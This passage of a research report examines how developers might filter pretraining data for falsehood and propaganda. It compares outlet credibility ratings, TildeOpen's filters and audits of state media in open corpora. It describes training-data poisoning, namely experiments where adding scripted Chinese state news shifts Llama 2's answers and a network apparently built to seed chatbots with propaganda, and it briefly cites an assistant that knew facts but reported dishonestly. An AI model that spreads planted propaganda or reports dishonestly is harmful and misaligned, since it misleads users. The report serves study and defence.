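- Searches: 30 billion × 5 = 150 billion, costing $150 million
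- Model processing: 30 billion × 5,000 = 150 trillion tokens, costing $15 million

The total cost is $165 million, and the model would process ten times as many tokens as the FineWeb corpus contains. At one claim per person per day, the same work would occupy 120 million people for a year.

Running one search per claim instead of five would cut the search cost to $30 million. Metropolitansky and Larson found that a single Bing query and five Google queries gave almost the same results in their test of missing context, though they did not measure whether the verdicts were correct. A developer could also save money by checking each repeated claim once and reusing the verdict.

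Checking a random sample of 100,000 pages would cost far less, $16,500 at the same prices. That is enough to estimate how common falsehoods are in a corpus, subject to the pipeline's own errors. The developer could also train a small classifier on the pipeline's verdicts, but it would mostly learn surface signs, like any scorer that reads only the page.

Edu-QuRating filters on estimated accuracy together with two teaching criteria, so training a model on its output could not show what accuracy alone contributes. A cleaner experiment would check the claims in a corpus sample, filter only on the verdicts, and compare a model trained on the filtered text with one trained on the same number of unfiltered tokens about the same subjects.

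### Credibility signals as a cheaper proxy

PASTEL, the method introduced in *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2023), uses questions about an article's text instead of fact-checking. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answers 19 questions about each news article, each in a separate prompt, on such things as missing evidence, sensationalism, spelling mistakes and calls to action. Each "yes" counts as a vote for misinformation, each "no" as a vote against, and "unsure" as an abstention.

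PASTEL combines its 19 votes using weak supervision, which means learning from noisy votes instead of correct labels. A statistical model estimates how much weight each vote deserves from how the votes agree and differ across many articles. A simple majority vote would treat a spelling mistake as seriously as missing evidence, and would count overlapping signals twice, such as citing no documents and citing no experts. The method requires no human verdicts, but if most of the signals respond to tone, the combined label will too.

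The researchers tested PASTEL on four collections of political and celebrity news, giving both classes of article equal weight in the F1.

| Method | F1 on the same collection | F1 on a different collection |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on human verdicts | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| PASTEL | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Asking Llama 2 directly whether the article contains misinformation | 0.57 | Not applicable |

For a varied web corpus, the right-hand column matters more, and PASTEL clearly beats the trained classifier there. But it missed 33% of the misinformation and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound articles. At those rates, if 1 page in 100 were misinformation, only about 6% of the pages PASTEL flagged would be misinformation.

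Articles that PASTEL caught triggered 7.6 signals on average, while those it missed triggered 0.9, so it is likely to miss falsehoods written in calm, tidy prose. Some signals, such as personal opinions and calls to action, would also count against honest advocacy. Another is whether reputable outlets have reported the same story, but the model is given only the article, so its answer is a guess.

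Running nineteen prompts on each of a billion 1,000-token pages would use 19 trillion tokens. At the earlier price, this would cost $1.9 million, about 1% of the cost of full checking. Rating whole outlets costs even less.

### Dates, disputes, fiction and quotations

Some claims were true when they were written but are false now. The Qatar Computing Research Institute's *Annotation Instructions Tutorial* gives the example of a statement by Donald Trump that the risk to most Americans was very low. Annotators must judge it by the date of the tweet. A corpus pipeline would need the same rule, along with a reliable date for each page and evidence from that time. Adding the date to an outdated page makes more sense than deleting the page, because the model can then learn that the fact changed.

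Labelling a contested claim either true or false may be wrong. One of the datasets that Ge and colleagues used has separate labels for conflicting and insufficient evidence, although they left claims with those labels out of their study. The label for insufficient evidence matters for obscure subjects. Metropolitansky and Larson counted a claim as unsupported if the searches returned nothing, and a corpus filter with that rule would penalise accurate pages on local history.

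Fiction is full of sentences that look like factual claims. *WildClaims* (2025) reports that automatic classifiers found check-worthy claims in 41% or 58% of the creative-writing messages in real chatbot conversations, depending on the extractor. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that examples and hypotheticals can also unfairly lower a text's score. A genre classifier should therefore filter out fiction before fact-checking.

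Debunkings repeat the falsehoods they correct. An extractor that drops the attribution could take the claim about DNA from "A viral post claims that the vaccine alters your DNA. It does not", find it false and penalise the correction. Annotators can identify quotations fairly reliably. In *Predicting Sentence-Level Factuality of News and Bias of Media Outlets* (2023), two people labelled 6,191 sentences as factual, biased or quotes with a kappa of 0.82, and they rarely disagreed about quotes. As well as keeping the attribution, the label has to record whether the writer endorses, rejects or merely passes on the quoted claim, because "Many people say the vaccine alters your DNA" may be a true report of what people say and still spread the falsehood.

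### Falsehood and dishonesty

Honest authors can be wrong, as when medical textbooks attributed most stomach ulcers to stress and diet before researchers showed that a bacterium causes many of them. A veracity filter using current evidence would reject those pages, even though their authors reported the best knowledge they had. The same filter would keep the earlier paragraph about Mayor Lind's "reckless rule", because both burglary figures are correct.

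Leite and colleagues use "misinformation" and "disinformation" interchangeably because classifying a text as true or false does not involve the author's intent. Dishonesty, like manipulation, depends on what the author knew or believed, which a web page rarely reveals.

Filtering for accuracy could still improve a model's factual knowledge, but a model can know the facts and not report them honestly, as the shopping assistant in the study by Liang and colleagues showed.

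## Comparing credibility ratings of news outlets, and using them as filters

A credibility rating gives a whole outlet or web domain one score for its journalistic reliability. A developer can filter pages with these ratings by looking up each page's domain in a table, which takes far less work than reading the page. Two widely used sets of ratings come from the American company NewsGuard and the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

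### How the raters score an outlet

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, lists nine criteria. Each is pass or fail, so an outlet gets all the points for a criterion or none.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Publishes no significant level of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors openly and regularly | 12.5 |
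| Separates news from opinion and discloses its point of view | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names those in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

At NewsGuard, a trained journalist assesses the site and asks the publisher to comment on any likely failure. At least one senior editor and the company's two chief executives then review the result. NewsGuard calls sites that score below 60 unreliable. It does not score satire sites or platforms where users publish directly.

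The score measures newsroom practice as well as accuracy. A site that publishes serious falsehoods but passes every criterion it can would lose 22 points for the falsehoods and probably 18 more, because failing the first criterion is a listed reason for failing the second. It would then score 60, or "credible with exceptions". An accurate blog whose anonymous author never issues corrections and mixes news with undisclosed opinion would lose 42.5 points and score 57.5. A filter with a cut-off of 60 would delete the blog and keep the site. The first case is unlikely, since a site full of falsehoods would often fail on headlines or corrections too, but the web has many blogs like the second.

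Media Bias/Fact Check rates factual reporting separately from bias. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* describes the site's 10-point scale for factual reporting, on which higher scores are worse and 7 or more means "low" or "very low". A dataset description, *Methods and Data*, lists six levels of factual reporting and eight bias categories. Five of the bias categories run from left to right and the other three are "questionable", "pro-science" and "conspiracy-pseudoscience", so the bias label covers more than politics.

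### Do the ratings agree, and do they last?

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compares six sets of expert ratings that together cover 11,520 domains. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The table shows some of the scores, converted to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Ad Fontes Media is another rating company. The last column comes from professional fact-checkers who rated 60 sites.

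| Outlet | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Common Dreams | withheld | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

All four raters rank the *Times* above Fox News and Fox News above Breitbart. They disagree about Common Dreams, a left-wing site that Media Bias/Fact Check ranks well above Fox News but the fact-checkers rank near the bottom.

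Even raters who agree on the order of outlets can produce very different filters. A cut-off of 0.60 would reject 80% of the domains that the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those that Ad Fontes Media rated. Much of this difference arises because the fact-checkers rated mostly poor sites. Raters who agree may also share a bias, which, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, would remain in any combination of the ratings.

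Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, found that NewsGuard's scores and coverage had been relatively stable since 2022, especially for the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada. According to a summary of the study on Fabio Giglietto's website, NewsGuard reviewed each source every 249 days on average but changed its score only about every 570 days. The summary also reports that between 2019 and 2024 the database grew from 2,375 to 12,288 sources and the average score fell from 71.8 to 63.6, mainly because NewsGuard added low-scoring sites.

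A "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy" label is much less stable than the score it is based on. The researchers repeated an earlier study of the links that politicians shared on Twitter, using versions of the database from different years. With the 2024 version, the share of "untrustworthy" links from the AfD, a German far-right party, roughly doubled, almost entirely because the website of the tabloid *Bild* had fallen below the cut-off of 60. (Reclassifying a single broadcaster also changed the findings of one corpus audit.) In the Twitter study, results based on the full score hardly changed, so a developer could sample pages in proportion to their outlet's score instead of deleting everything below a cut-off. NewsGuard has also replaced its red and green labels with the score, as its *Note to Users* explains.

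The same researchers' conference slides, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), point out that outsiders can't reproduce or validate NewsGuard's ratings. About 76% of the rated sources are American. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on Twitter/X, found that the most shared domains NewsGuard had not rated included genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India.

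### Combined and predicted scores

Very few domains have a credibility rating. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025) counted 132.5 million domains, treating subdomains as separate, in the December 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many pretraining corpora draw on. The combined list that Lin and colleagues published would cover fewer than one in 10,000 of those domains.

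Merging more lists helps a little. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* cover 24,118 domains in more than 100 countries. The organisation converts each rater's verdicts to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them. A site on a blacklist of fake news gets 0 from that rater. A university in the Shanghai ranking gets 1, because the method assumes that leading universities publish credible information. Fact-checks of single pages also count, adjusted for the site's traffic because popular sites attract more scrutiny. Every rater has equal weight, and a site on only one list gets that list's score.

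Few of these ratings are based on fact-checked articles. *CRED-1* (2026), an open list of 2,672 domains drawn mostly from earlier lists of unreliable sites, found fact-checked claims for only 67 of the domains (2.5%).

Models could in principle predict scores for domains that have no rating. Kondrup and colleagues trained models to predict a domain's combined score from its text or from its links to other domains. Guessing the average score for every domain gave a mean error of 0.167 on the 0-to-1 scale. The text model reduced the error to 0.137, and the best link model reduced it to 0.129, which is 23% lower than guessing the average. An error of that size could easily put a site with a middling score on the wrong side of a cut-off.

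*A data-driven approach to supporting fact-checking and mitigating misinformation and disinformation* (2026) reports moderate accuracy on its test data and high accuracy on independent datasets. Its most useful inputs were based on PageRank, which scores a site by how many other sites link to it and how prominent those sites are. Good journalism attracts links, but a small honest site may have few, and sites in an organised network can link to each other.

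A developer could instead ask a language model to rate each outlet. Yang and Menczer tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2025). The models' ratings correlated much more strongly with one another (an average rank correlation of 0.79) than with those of human experts (0.50). All nine models favoured liberal American outlets by default, and telling a model to play a partisan moved its ratings towards that party. Larger models more often declined to rate an outlet for lack of information, so they would help least with the obscure sites that human raters also leave unrated. *The Simulation of Judgment in LLMs* (2025), by Loru and colleagues, compared six models with NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. It also found political asymmetries, along with a tendency to mistake the style of a text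 for its reliability. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may be able to rate more outlets.

Outlet ratings can also serve as training labels for a classifier that reads articles. Researchers label every article from a low-rated outlet as misinformation, which gives them a large training set without annotating articles individually. But a classifier that has only learned to recognise particular outlets will not work on new ones. *Yesterday's News* (2024) introduces a benchmark that tests detectors on unfamiliar publishers, topics and events, and argues that current detectors do not generalise well enough. It also notes that methods meant to fix this had not been tested enough on large, diverse data. The classifier that Leite and colleagues trained on human verdicts did far worse on a different news collection, but the technique counts of Faye and colleagues still helped with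 unfamiliar outlets.

### Is NewsGuard biased against conservative outlets?

NewsGuard's *Detox Your AI* offers AI companies ratings of 35,000 sources to use in training models and retrieving web pages. Critics say using the ratings would build a political bias into the models. The Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias* reports a tally by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative media watchdog, in which NewsGuard gave left-leaning outlets an average of 91 points and conservative ones 66.

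The Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* makes its case by comparing individual scores. China Daily, a Chinese state-owned outlet, has 44.5 points, while Newsmax, a conservative American one, has 20. Almost all of the gap comes from the 22-point criterion on false content, which China Daily passes and Newsmax fails.

NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, told the Free Beacon that the examples were cherry-picked, since Fox News, the *New York Post* and many other conservative outlets score well above China Daily. Fox News also scores 20 points higher than its left-leaning rival MSNBC. Skibinski said Newsmax lost the 22 points because it had published enough false or misleading claims, while China Daily had not published them often enough to lose those points. He conceded that China's control of information may prevent anyone from proving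 some of China Daily's claims false, but he preferred accepting that limit to guessing.

For a developer who wants to remove propaganda, that concession matters more than the comparison with Newsmax. A government that suppresses contrary evidence can raise its own outlets' scores, at least on the most heavily weighted criterion. A cut-off of 60 would still remove China Daily, but sampling by score would keep more than twice as much of China Daily as of Newsmax.

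Lühring and colleagues think an inherent bias against conservative sources is unlikely. In *NewsGuard* (2025), a press release from their institute, the Complexity Science Hub, Lühring says that the United States has many right-wing sites that do not follow professional editorial practices. The researchers also checked samples by hand and found that NewsGuard misses almost no news sites with substantial traffic. The summary of their study gives average scores of 26.4 for right-leaning sources and 60.6 for left-leaning ones. This gap is larger than the one in the critics' tally, which covered better-known outlets.

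Neither gap settles the dispute, because lower scores could come from worse editorial practice or harsher judgement. The first explanation relies on NewsGuard's own criteria, some of which require discretion, such as deciding which topics are "important" or when wording is "opinionated". Other raters' agreement with NewsGuard is evidence against a bias peculiar to the company, but not against one that raters share. A better test would give analysts articles and site policies with the outlet's name removed and its political cues reversed, and compare the scores.

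Raters also make ordinary mistakes. The Free Beacon challenged a passage in its assessment that called one of its articles false, and NewsGuard removed the passage without admitting an error. The Free Beacon scores 80, having lost 20 points for disclosing its owner in the wrong place and not disclosing its conservative perspective, neither of which makes an article false.

### Conflicts with American regulators

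In 2024 Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to technology platforms and questioned whether they act in "good faith" if they rely on NewsGuard. The phrase comes from Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability when they moderate content.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from NewsGuard while investigating alleged advertising boycotts of conservative websites. NewsGuard sued on 6 February 2026, calling the investigation retaliation for protected speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026). Its complaint also challenges a condition on the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and IPG, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The FTC replied that NewsGuard could not show retaliation, as Foretek (2026) reported in *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's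 Bid To Block Investigation*. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), a commentary hostile to the FTC, traces the dispute to Newsmax.

The FTC withdrew its demand for documents after a settlement. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, NewsGuard told the court that the settlement increased the harm by discouraging advertising agencies from buying its services. Judge Dabney Friedrich denied a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and the company appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about that harm at a hearing on 6 October 2026. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December. The case is about the FTC's conduct, so a decision would not show whether the ratings are fair.

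So far there is little sign that AI developers train on the disputed ratings. Skibinski said that AI companies license only a subset of NewsGuard's data, covering Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, and not its data on American news sites. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon that they do not train on NewsGuard's data, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not respond.

### TildeOpen's filters for Russian propaganda

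The Latvian company Tilde filtered propaganda out of the pretraining corpus for a model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens in 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) say they believe no earlier language model used such a filter.

Bergmanis and colleagues worried mainly about the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat. They say the French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 as a system of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently aimed more at language models' training data than at human readers. They also cite a NewsGuard audit in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of responses. NewsGuard sells protection against this problem, and the figure does not separate what chatbots learned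 in training from what they found by searching the web.

The first filter removed whole domains in every language. Its blacklists included known sources of disinformation, the Pravda network, and outlets restricted under European Union sanctions. A blacklist suits a network like Pravda because about 190 entries can remove millions of articles, but it misses any new domains the operators register until those are added.

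In the remaining Russian text, the researchers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strong anti-Western sentiment. They therefore added a second filter for Russian only:

1. They sorted the documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic.
2. They looked for clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects.
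3. They deleted the documents in those clusters, about 5% of the Russian documents.

The 5% excludes pages removed by the blacklists, for which the paper gives no figure. After all filtering, 77.5 billion tokens of Russian remained.

In their ethics section, Bergmanis and colleagues defend the sanctions filter as a legal obligation. They defend the topic filter by arguing that Russian law has suppressed one side of the debate. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine has been punishable by up to 15 years in prison since March 2022, and a law of December 2022 effectively bans public support for LGBT rights. Russian web pages on these subjects are therefore unusually likely to repeat the state's view, while writers in the corpus's other languages can disagree with their governments.

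This is a reasonable argument about the average page, but the method sorts pages by subject, regardless of the position they take. The method also applies to pages by Russian speakers in Ukraine, Latvia and elsewhere, not all of whom are subject to Russian law, and to pages written before 2022. The table shows both filters applied to some invented Russian-language pages. The topic filter's results are guesses because they depend on the exact clusters.

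| Page | Domain blacklist | Topic filter |
|---|---|---|
| A sanctioned broadcaster's article justifying the invasion | Removes it | Would remove it |
| The same article on a newly registered site | Keeps it | Probably removes it |
| An exiled journalist's report on Russian war crimes | Keeps it | Probably removes it |
| A family memoir of the siege of Leningrad | Keeps it | Probably removes it |
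| The sanctioned broadcaster's weather forecast | Removes it | Would keep it |
| An unlisted site's false claim that sanctions have made Russians richer | Keeps it | May keep it |

The topic filter would thus remove some of the best evidence against the propaganda, in the language a Russian-speaking user is likely to use to ask about it. The model could still learn the facts from other languages. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that their strict filtering may lose cultural and social nuance, for instance from forums.

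They did not measure any effect of either filter on the model. A comparison run without the filters would have cost too much, and they did not formally evaluate safety or political bias. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. Their benchmarks cover grammar, reading comprehension, exam questions and translation, none of which would reveal a change in political claims. They explain that most existing bias tests are in English and that machine translation would not make them valid for Latvia or Estonia. But they could have run a narrower test, such as having the model complete Russian sentences about the invasion and counting how often it repeated official claims. They could also have trained two much smaller models, one with the filtered pages and one without, to see whether the filters caused any difference.

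### Judging a page by its outlet

Rating news by domain means assuming that an outlet's articles are all of similar quality, which Lin and colleagues say is rarely, perhaps never, true. They note that the *New York Times* can be factually accurate but slanted, and that low-quality sites often reprint articles from the Associated Press. Da San Martino and colleagues made the same point about propagandistic outlets, which publish objective articles to gain credibility.

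To see how this affects a filter, suppose a corpus has 100,000 news articles, 10,000 of them from low-rated outlets. Assume 30% of the articles from those outlets seriously mislead readers, compared with 3% of the rest.

| | Misleading | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rated outlets (deleted) | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Other outlets (kept) | 2,700 | 87,300 | 90,000 |

The rating is informative, since an article from a low-rated outlet is ten times as likely to mislead. But 70% of the deleted articles are sound, and almost half of the misleading ones remain. Losing reprinted agency reports would matter little if the originals stayed in the corpus, but losing a small town's only news site would matter more.

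Most web pages are not news, and criteria about corrections and editors hardly apply to shop listings, forum threads, recipes or personal blogs. Lin and colleagues left YouTube, WordPress, Blogspot and Medium out of their analysis because these are not usually considered news sites, and no single score could describe the millions of people who publish on them. Propaganda also appears outside news sites. In one corpus audit, only 12% of the pages that matched Chinese state text came from known government or news domains.

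A developer therefore needs a rule for unrated domains. Dropping them would delete nearly the whole web, and keeping them would let in most copies of that state text. Matching pages against known propaganda articles would catch copies on any domain, but it would miss paraphrases and could flag criticism that quotes the original at length.

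## Audits of training corpora and experiments that add propaganda

Researchers can look for propaganda in a training corpus by matching its text instead of its domains, or add propaganda to a model's training and see what changes. Waight, Yang and colleagues did both in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), as part of six linked studies of China and 37 other countries.

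They call the material "state-coordinated media" because people often use "propaganda" as a political weapon. The term covers text that a government scripted or selected, whether or not the text is false or uses persuasion techniques.

### Chinese state text in an open corpus

The researchers compared two collections of articles with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. One collection contains 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that an earlier study had traced to government scripts. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the political thought of Xi Jinping.

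To find matches, the researchers listed every run of five consecutive words in each document and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists. If no run repeats within a document, this is the number of shared runs divided by the square root of the product of the two totals. It is 0 for documents with no runs in common and 1 for documents with identical runs. They counted 0.2 or more as a match. For example, an article with 100 runs and a web page with 400 would need to share 40 runs, since 40 / √(100 × 400) = 0.2. The threshold is low because web pages also contain advertisements and other articles. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs with scores between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

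Over 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated text. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate. By the same method, only 0.13% of the documents matched Chinese Wikipedia, so matches with state-coordinated text were about 12 times as common.

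Most matching documents share passages with a state article rather than reprinting it in full. Waight and colleagues think this is mainly because standard official phrasing has spread across the Chinese internet. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Blacklisting these ten sites would achieve little because they account for less than 1% of all matches. Deleting every matching document would be more thorough, but it would also remove pages that only repeat an official phrase, and almost a quarter of the Chinese documents containing one of the political keywords.

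### What commercial models remember

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training corpora, so the researchers tested whether these companies' models had memorised state-coordinated text. They used a statistical model to select the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish this text from the rest of CulturaX, and 1,000 typical of the rest. Many phrases in the second group are website boilerplate, such as copyright notices.

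The researchers gave each commercial model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending by edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. They divided this number by the length of the longer text and counted the phrase as memorised if the score was below 0.4. Two 20-character endings could therefore differ by up to seven changes.

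Five GPT and Claude models reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general web phrases. To test whether the official phrases were just easy to guess, the researchers counted how many different endings followed each ten-word opening in their texts. Only 6% of the state-coordinated openings always had the same ending, compared with 44% of the general ones, so the official phrases should have been harder to guess. The models also reproduced some randomly chosen short paragraphs from widely reprinted articles. These results are good evidence that the models saw such text in training, but not that it changed their political answers.

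### Adding scripted news to Llama 2

To test for an effect on answers, the researchers gave Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, continued pretraining on Chinese text. They chose it partly because its original corpus contained very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three sets of documents:

1. Newspaper articles scripted by the government.
2. Unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, with the same broad topics, years and lengths as the scripted ones.
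3. General Chinese web pages from CulturaX of similar length, excluding pages that resembled state-coordinated text.

The training used LoRA, a method that adjusts a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the first checkpoint was trained on no more than 3.3 million tokens of added text. They then fine-tuned every checkpoint on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, almost all in English, so that it could answer questions.

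GPT-4o compared each checkpoint's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the fine-tuning. After 6,400 scripted examples, GPT-4o judged the new answer more favourable to China almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, but the following answers from the final checkpoints give some idea of the size of the change.

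| Added text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| General web pages | Yes, the Communist Party leads a unitary system |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy that fully reflects "people's democracy" |

Scripted news, unscripted news and Chinese web pages all made the model more favourable to China, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The web pages control for the possibility that any Chinese text changes how a mostly English model answers in Chinese, and the unscripted news controls for the possibility that ordinary news about the government makes the model more favourable. The extra effect of scripted news therefore probably comes from the scripted writing itself, perhaps because it contains more praise or repeats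 the same wording. However, the two sets of news were matched on topics as broad as "local politics", so they may still describe different events.

The unscripted articles also shifted the model's answers, so a filter that removed only scripted articles would leave some of the influence in the corpus.

The main result also held for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Scripted news had a larger effect on answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, than on answers in Korean. The effect was smaller when the researchers translated the fine-tuning data into Chinese, and much smaller for questions about other countries.

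Waight and colleagues caution that they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. They trained their models on the propaganda last, and later text tends to have more influence. Commercial post-training also uses far more than the experiment's 6,706 examples. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that small amounts of slanted text included in pretraining from the start also shift a base model's preferences on the topics covered, but that later fine-tuning removes most of the shift in larger models.

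### Comparing answers across languages

If state media influences commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75% of the time for questions about China and 53% of the time for other questions.

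Language models used as judges rated the Chinese answer about China as more favourable in 69% to 88% of comparisons for four GPT and Claude models. The difference was bigger for the larger model from each company. Questions that users asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites gave similar results. These models are now old, but Waight and colleagues report replicating the memorisation, language and cross-country results with the newest models available at publication.

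The cross-country study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language, so a country's own media probably supply much of the training text in that language. The researchers asked four models about each country's government, institutions and leaders in English and in the local language. Answers in the local language tended to be more favourable where Reporters Without Borders ranked the press as less free. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar or the local ones were slightly less favourable. The pattern was the same when the researchers used Spanish instead of English for comparison.

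This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Even in China, people who write in Chinese may have reasons other than state control for viewing their country more favourably than people who write in English do.

Waight and colleagues say that none of the six studies is decisive alone and that each result has other possible explanations, some more benign. Finding state text in an open corpus does not show that a commercial developer trained on it, and the Llama experiment does not show what happened inside GPT-4o. They argue that state influence on training data best explains the six results together. That seems reasonable for the direction of the effect in China, but the size of the effect in a commercial model is unknown. Measuring it would require training a comparable model without state-influenced text.

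### State media in FineWeb

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, audited far more governments but searched only by domain. They took a list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much control governments have over the media, and extracted every page in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, that came from those outlets' websites. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles in 114 languages. About half are repeat copies from different crawls. The researchers kept these copies because models also train on them.

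"State media" here includes both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and government-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. State media made up less than 1% of English pages in every crawl, but the share of those state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

| Share of English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
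| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the whole corpus thus grew only slightly, while independent public media almost disappeared. Li and colleagues identify two likely causes. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones held steady. From late 2024, the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold as publishers opted out of web crawling, while controlled outlets lost far fewer. Filtering out controlled outlets would not restore the independent pages, because a developer would need the publishers' permission to include them.

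Some of the 93% also depends on how the State Media Monitor database classifies American broadcasters. In 2025, it moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from "independent" to "controlled", and the researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year. As a result, 58% of the 15.7 million English pages from American state media count as controlled, including pages published years before the change. Under the earlier label, none would. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share of state media still rises from 33% to 82%, so the reclassification makes the figures higher but does not explain the rise.

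The label also does not show whose views an outlet promotes. Radio Free Asia, which often reports critically on China, now has the same broad label as China's state news agency.

State media is much more common in some other languages. It supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. In Norwegian Nynorsk (7.7%) and Māori (6.8%), all the state media pages come from independent broadcasters, so a high share does not always indicate government control. Deleting those pages would remove some of the better text available in the two languages.

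For Chinese, the share is 0.2%, well below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The two corpora differ, and a search by domain misses copies on other sites.

Li and colleagues tested retrieval, in which a model reads documents found by a search before it answers. Giving models articles from a country's state media moved their answers to questions about disputed territories towards that country's claims. The study did not train a model on these articles, so the result is not evidence about what models learn in pretraining.

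### Left- and right-leaning documents

Other audits measure left or right slant in ordinary political content. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and had two language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4% of documents in the pretraining and mid-training corpora were left- or right-leaning, compared with about 2.5% in the post-training data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.7 to 2.6 times in the earlier stages and by 4.5 to 6.3 times in post-training.

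These numbers are approximate. In a test on American news articles, the labelling method found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so it may understate the imbalance. It also wrongly gave a political label to 14% of the neutral articles. The error rate must be lower on recipes and product pages, or the method would have flagged far more than 5.4% of the corpus. As with rare propaganda, many of the flagged documents could still be false alarms.

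The researchers also compared the positions expressed in documents and by models on eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment, and found an average correlation of 0.88. They state that this does not establish a cause. The positions in the four pretraining and mid-training corpora were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's positions would probably correlate almost as strongly with a corpus it was not trained on as with its own.

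A document's political leaning does not show whether it is propaganda or whether it is honest. A careful argument for higher welfare spending counts as left-leaning, and a misleading advertisement for a diet pill counts as neutral. Balancing left- and right-leaning documents would not remove manipulative writing from either side.

### Learned stance and learned style

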